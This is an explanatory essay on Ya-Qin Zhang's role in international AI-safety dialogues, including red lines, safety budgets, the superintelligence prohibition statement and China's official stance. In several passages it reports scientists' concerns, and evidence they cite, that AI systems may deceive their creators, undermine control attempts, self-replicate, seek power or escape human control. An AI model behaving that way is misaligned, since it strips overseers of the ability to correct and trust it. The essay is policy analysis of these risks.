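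Zhang, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) from 18 to 20 October 2023. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, about two weeks before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio and Yao, who also works at Tsinghua, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, and some signed a joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists Zhang among the signatories.

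The Oxford signers gave a rough timeframe and specific mechanisms, which the May sentence had left out. They wrote that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", that it might soon help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control altogether. Zhang tends to say "catastrophic" when he speaks for himself, which is weaker than "existential".

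They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including copies of open-source models, and to make the developers of the most advanced models accept independent audits. They also wanted red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately. A developer can do this if the model runs only on its own computers, but nobody can once thousands of people have downloaded it.

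Four more meetings followed:

| Meeting | Main demand | Did Zhang sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration and audits of powerful models | Yes |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Yes |
| Venice, September 2024 | Proof of safety before release, and an international body for regulators | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safeguards against AI systems that deceive their makers | Unconfirmed |
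| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks | Yes |

Zhang may not have signed the Shanghai statement. An unofficial copy of the IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has his name beneath the statement, but the names there may list everyone who has taken part in the series. The organisers did not mention him among the prominent attendees.

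### Red lines and how to enforce them

In Beijing, the scientists set out red lines, saying that nobody should develop AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Zhang repeated the rules on copying, self-improvement and power in an essay that June. He makes five proposals on governance in the essay and introduces them as a way to help bring AI into full use.

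The Beijing meeting also drew signatures from people who had not signed the 2023 statement, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI, one of China's main model developers, ByteDance's head of research, and Edward Tian, the chairman of AsiaInfo, on whose board Zhang sits. The scientists then presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers.

The Venice statement was mostly about how to check for the forbidden behaviours. It appears in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a more capable model would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is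 safe. Governments could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.

An international body would coordinate the national regulators, and countries could deny market access to those that ignored the common standards. Because rival governments would not trust each other's claims about AI, the signers asked for research into ways of checking them without exposing secrets, through audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. Zhang therefore endorsed a kind of prohibition a year before he joined the better-known call to ban superintelligence.

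The Shanghai meeting took up deception, one of the red lines. By July 2025 the scientists thought they had evidence that some existing AI systems had both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and for systems that are safe by design.

### The London declaration

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and all four founders attended. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), an account from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, lists Zhang among the signers.

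The London declaration is mainly about people who use AI to attack others. The signers argue that AI lets less skilled attackers cause harm and increases the harm that any attacker can cause. Anyone with access to certain frontier models may now be able to carry out a cyberattack that once took specialists weeks. These models can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

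The signers predict that, on current trends, groups and individuals with "minimal capacity" will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year", or by about April 2027. The attacks they warn of include shutting down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets and air traffic control. They think slow preparations have now made some damage likely, but that urgent action can keep it from spreading through a whole society. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

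Five months later, a small team of programmers in California said they had used AI to build a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could easily compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reported the claim in September 2026. The claim fits the prediction fairly well, because a small private group says it has a weapon that could cause harm on a national scale. But the team did not release the worm, and its members could already program, while the harder part of the prediction is about people with almost no skill.

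The declaration mainly proposes controlling when AI models are released. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability at which a model must be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. During the delay, trusted security teams would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. The signers want these rules in a "legal compact" because they don't think voluntary promises are enough. For models with the strongest hacking abilities, developers would also check users' identities and watch for misuse.

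They consider delay especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers can't recall afterwards. Many Chinese companies release their models in this form and say that open weights help defenders, because security teams can inspect and modify the models for their own use, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes. This is true, but it isn't an argument against a temporary delay, since defenders would still get the model, and before attackers did.

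There is some movement in this direction. In September 2026, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Brian Tse's organisation Concordia AI, reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model. Zhipu may have had its own reasons, and the report is not evidence that the London declaration influenced the company.

The signers expect the same pattern in biology, but at a slower pace. They write that in two years frontier models went from performing well below doctoral-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. They want governments to require companies that make custom DNA to screen every order for dangerous sequences. They also suggest removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, though they admit this would only slow its spread.

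The official English version mentions trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a translator's slip, since Chinese uses units of ten thousand and a hundred million for large numbers.

Loss of control, the danger behind most of the Beijing red lines, appears only briefly at the end of the declaration, as one of the risks still to come. The declaration also seems inconsistent with Zhang's own ranking of dangers. In December 2025, he ranked the information world as the least dangerous area. Four months later, he signed the declaration, which describes societies as "nowhere near prepared" for cyberattacks. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been thinking of fake content in December rather than hacking. A cyberattack can also shut down a hospital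 or a power station, so his information and physical worlds are not clearly separate.

### How much money should go to safety?

Zhang's best-known proposal of his own is that AI developers should spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk. He made it on 24 March 2024 at the China Development Forum, a yearly conference in Beijing, according to Yicai Global's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. His reason, as usual, was that AI will become riskier as it moves into machines and living bodies. He said scientists and entrepreneurs should therefore "simultaneously develop and govern".

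This reasoning supports spending more on safety now, before the difficult systems arrive, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 10 percent and not 5 or 30. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who spoke on Zhang's panel, said that misusing AI is cheap and guarding against misuse is very expensive, which helps the case for a fixed share. Companies have little reason to pay for that protection when most of the benefit goes to other people.

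Ten percent is also much less than Zhang had asked for with others five months earlier. In the Oxford statement, he and his co-signers called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. At the time, Zhang said it was crucial for governments and companies to "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering". The comparison is rough because Yicai's report uses the word "funds", which could mean a company's whole AI budget and not just its research budget.

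Zhang then returned to the larger figure in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. He and 24 co-authors, including Bengio, Yao, Russell and David Krueger, asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. They also wanted developers to say in advance which precautions they would take if a model turned out to have particular dangerous abilities. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.

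Zhang probably thinks a third is desirable and a tenth is something he can ask of an audience of Chinese officials and executives. By the Venice meeting that September, even the joint demand had become vaguer. The signers wanted global safety funds to grow into "a significant fraction" of spending on AI research.

It is unclear whether any company or government adopted the 10 percent figure, and it would be hard to check. Companies can count some work, such as making a chatbot more reliable, as either safety research or ordinary product development, so a company could reach 10 percent by relabeling existing work.

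### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter that Zhang declined to sign, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments should not lift until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be built "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed, including 5,000 through a parallel petition.

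The evidence that Zhang signed is a newspaper report from the day the statement was released. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names him and Yao as Chinese scientists who signed. It identifies Zhang by his posts at Baidu and AIR, so a mix-up with a namesake is unlikely. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter that month highlighted Yao's signature but not Zhang's. It also mentioned Peng Zhang, a different person who is an AI executive.

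Like those behind the 2023 statement, the organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", in this case of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and they borrowed this part of their method from it. The 2025 signers agreed on what governments should do about the danger, whereas the 2023 signers agreed only that it deserved attention. Extinction, which was in the sentence people signed in 2023, appears only in the introduction to the 2025 text, as the last in a list of concerns that begins with people losing their economic role. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could therefore sign the 2025 text because they fear mass unemployment.

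The two conditions are less clear than the demand. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether the public support must come from one country or all of them. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but the poll didn't measure opinion in China.

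How much the prohibition would restrict Zhang's own field depends on how superintelligence is defined. The statement's introduction defines it as AI that outperforms all humans by a significant margin, while Zhang defines AGI as AI that surpasses 95 percent of them. He can therefore work towards AGI and oppose superintelligence without contradicting himself. But the gap may be small in practice, since a system that beats nearly everyone at nearly everything, including AI research, could help its makers build superintelligence quickly.

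His signature is harder to reconcile with his reason for rejecting the pause letter, which was that one company or country can't hold back another. Perhaps he sees a difference between stopping work already under way and agreeing not to build something that doesn't exist yet. The second is easier to ask of people, but a country that suspects its rival of cheating has the same reason to go ahead in both cases.

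### Where the Chinese government stood in autumn 2026

The Chinese government has come close to Zhang on the dangers of AI but not on prohibition. In September 2026, several leaders of American AI companies renewed calls to slow the most advanced development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement, proposed a coordinated approach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

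During the same days, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political system (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026). He wanted China to build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks soon, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke wrote in her Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

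That contrast was already somewhat oversimplified. The same month, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had identified loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

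Most of what Zhang has asked for fits the Chinese government's stated position. Chinese leaders say they want human control of AI, protection against misuse and cooperation with other countries. Zhang has called the splitting of AI into rival national systems the greatest current risk. Only the prohibition he has asked for clearly goes further than the government does, though *Qiushi* has now described roughly the danger it is meant to prevent.

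### Would a ban just help whoever ignored it?

Critics of restraint usually argue that it helps the other side. Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Lee quotes this alongside the Chinese complaint about a Cold War playbook, which reflects much the same suspicion. Both sides were reacting to proposals for a slowdown in 2026, not to the superintelligence statement, but the argument applies to the statement at least as well. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, a country that respected the ban could lose everything to one that broke it.

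Russell, who signed the statement, says in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He describes it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers say could well cause human extinction. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the signers oppose progress, because the prohibition would end once its conditions were met. But it doesn't answer the worry about rivals, since a country that waits for scientific consensus can still fall behind one that doesn't.

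The Venice statement, which Zhang had signed a year earlier, offers a better reply. Its signers point out that trusted methods of verification have allowed hostile states to make agreements before. If each government could check the other's largest training runs, for example through mechanisms in the chips, neither would have to rely on trust. A country that can't control its own superintelligence would also gain nothing by building it first. Both points are sound, but the first depends on tools that researchers still have to develop and on governments being willing to use them.

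When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail. Verifying a ban would require both countries to let inspectors or monitoring devices into their most valuable data centres.
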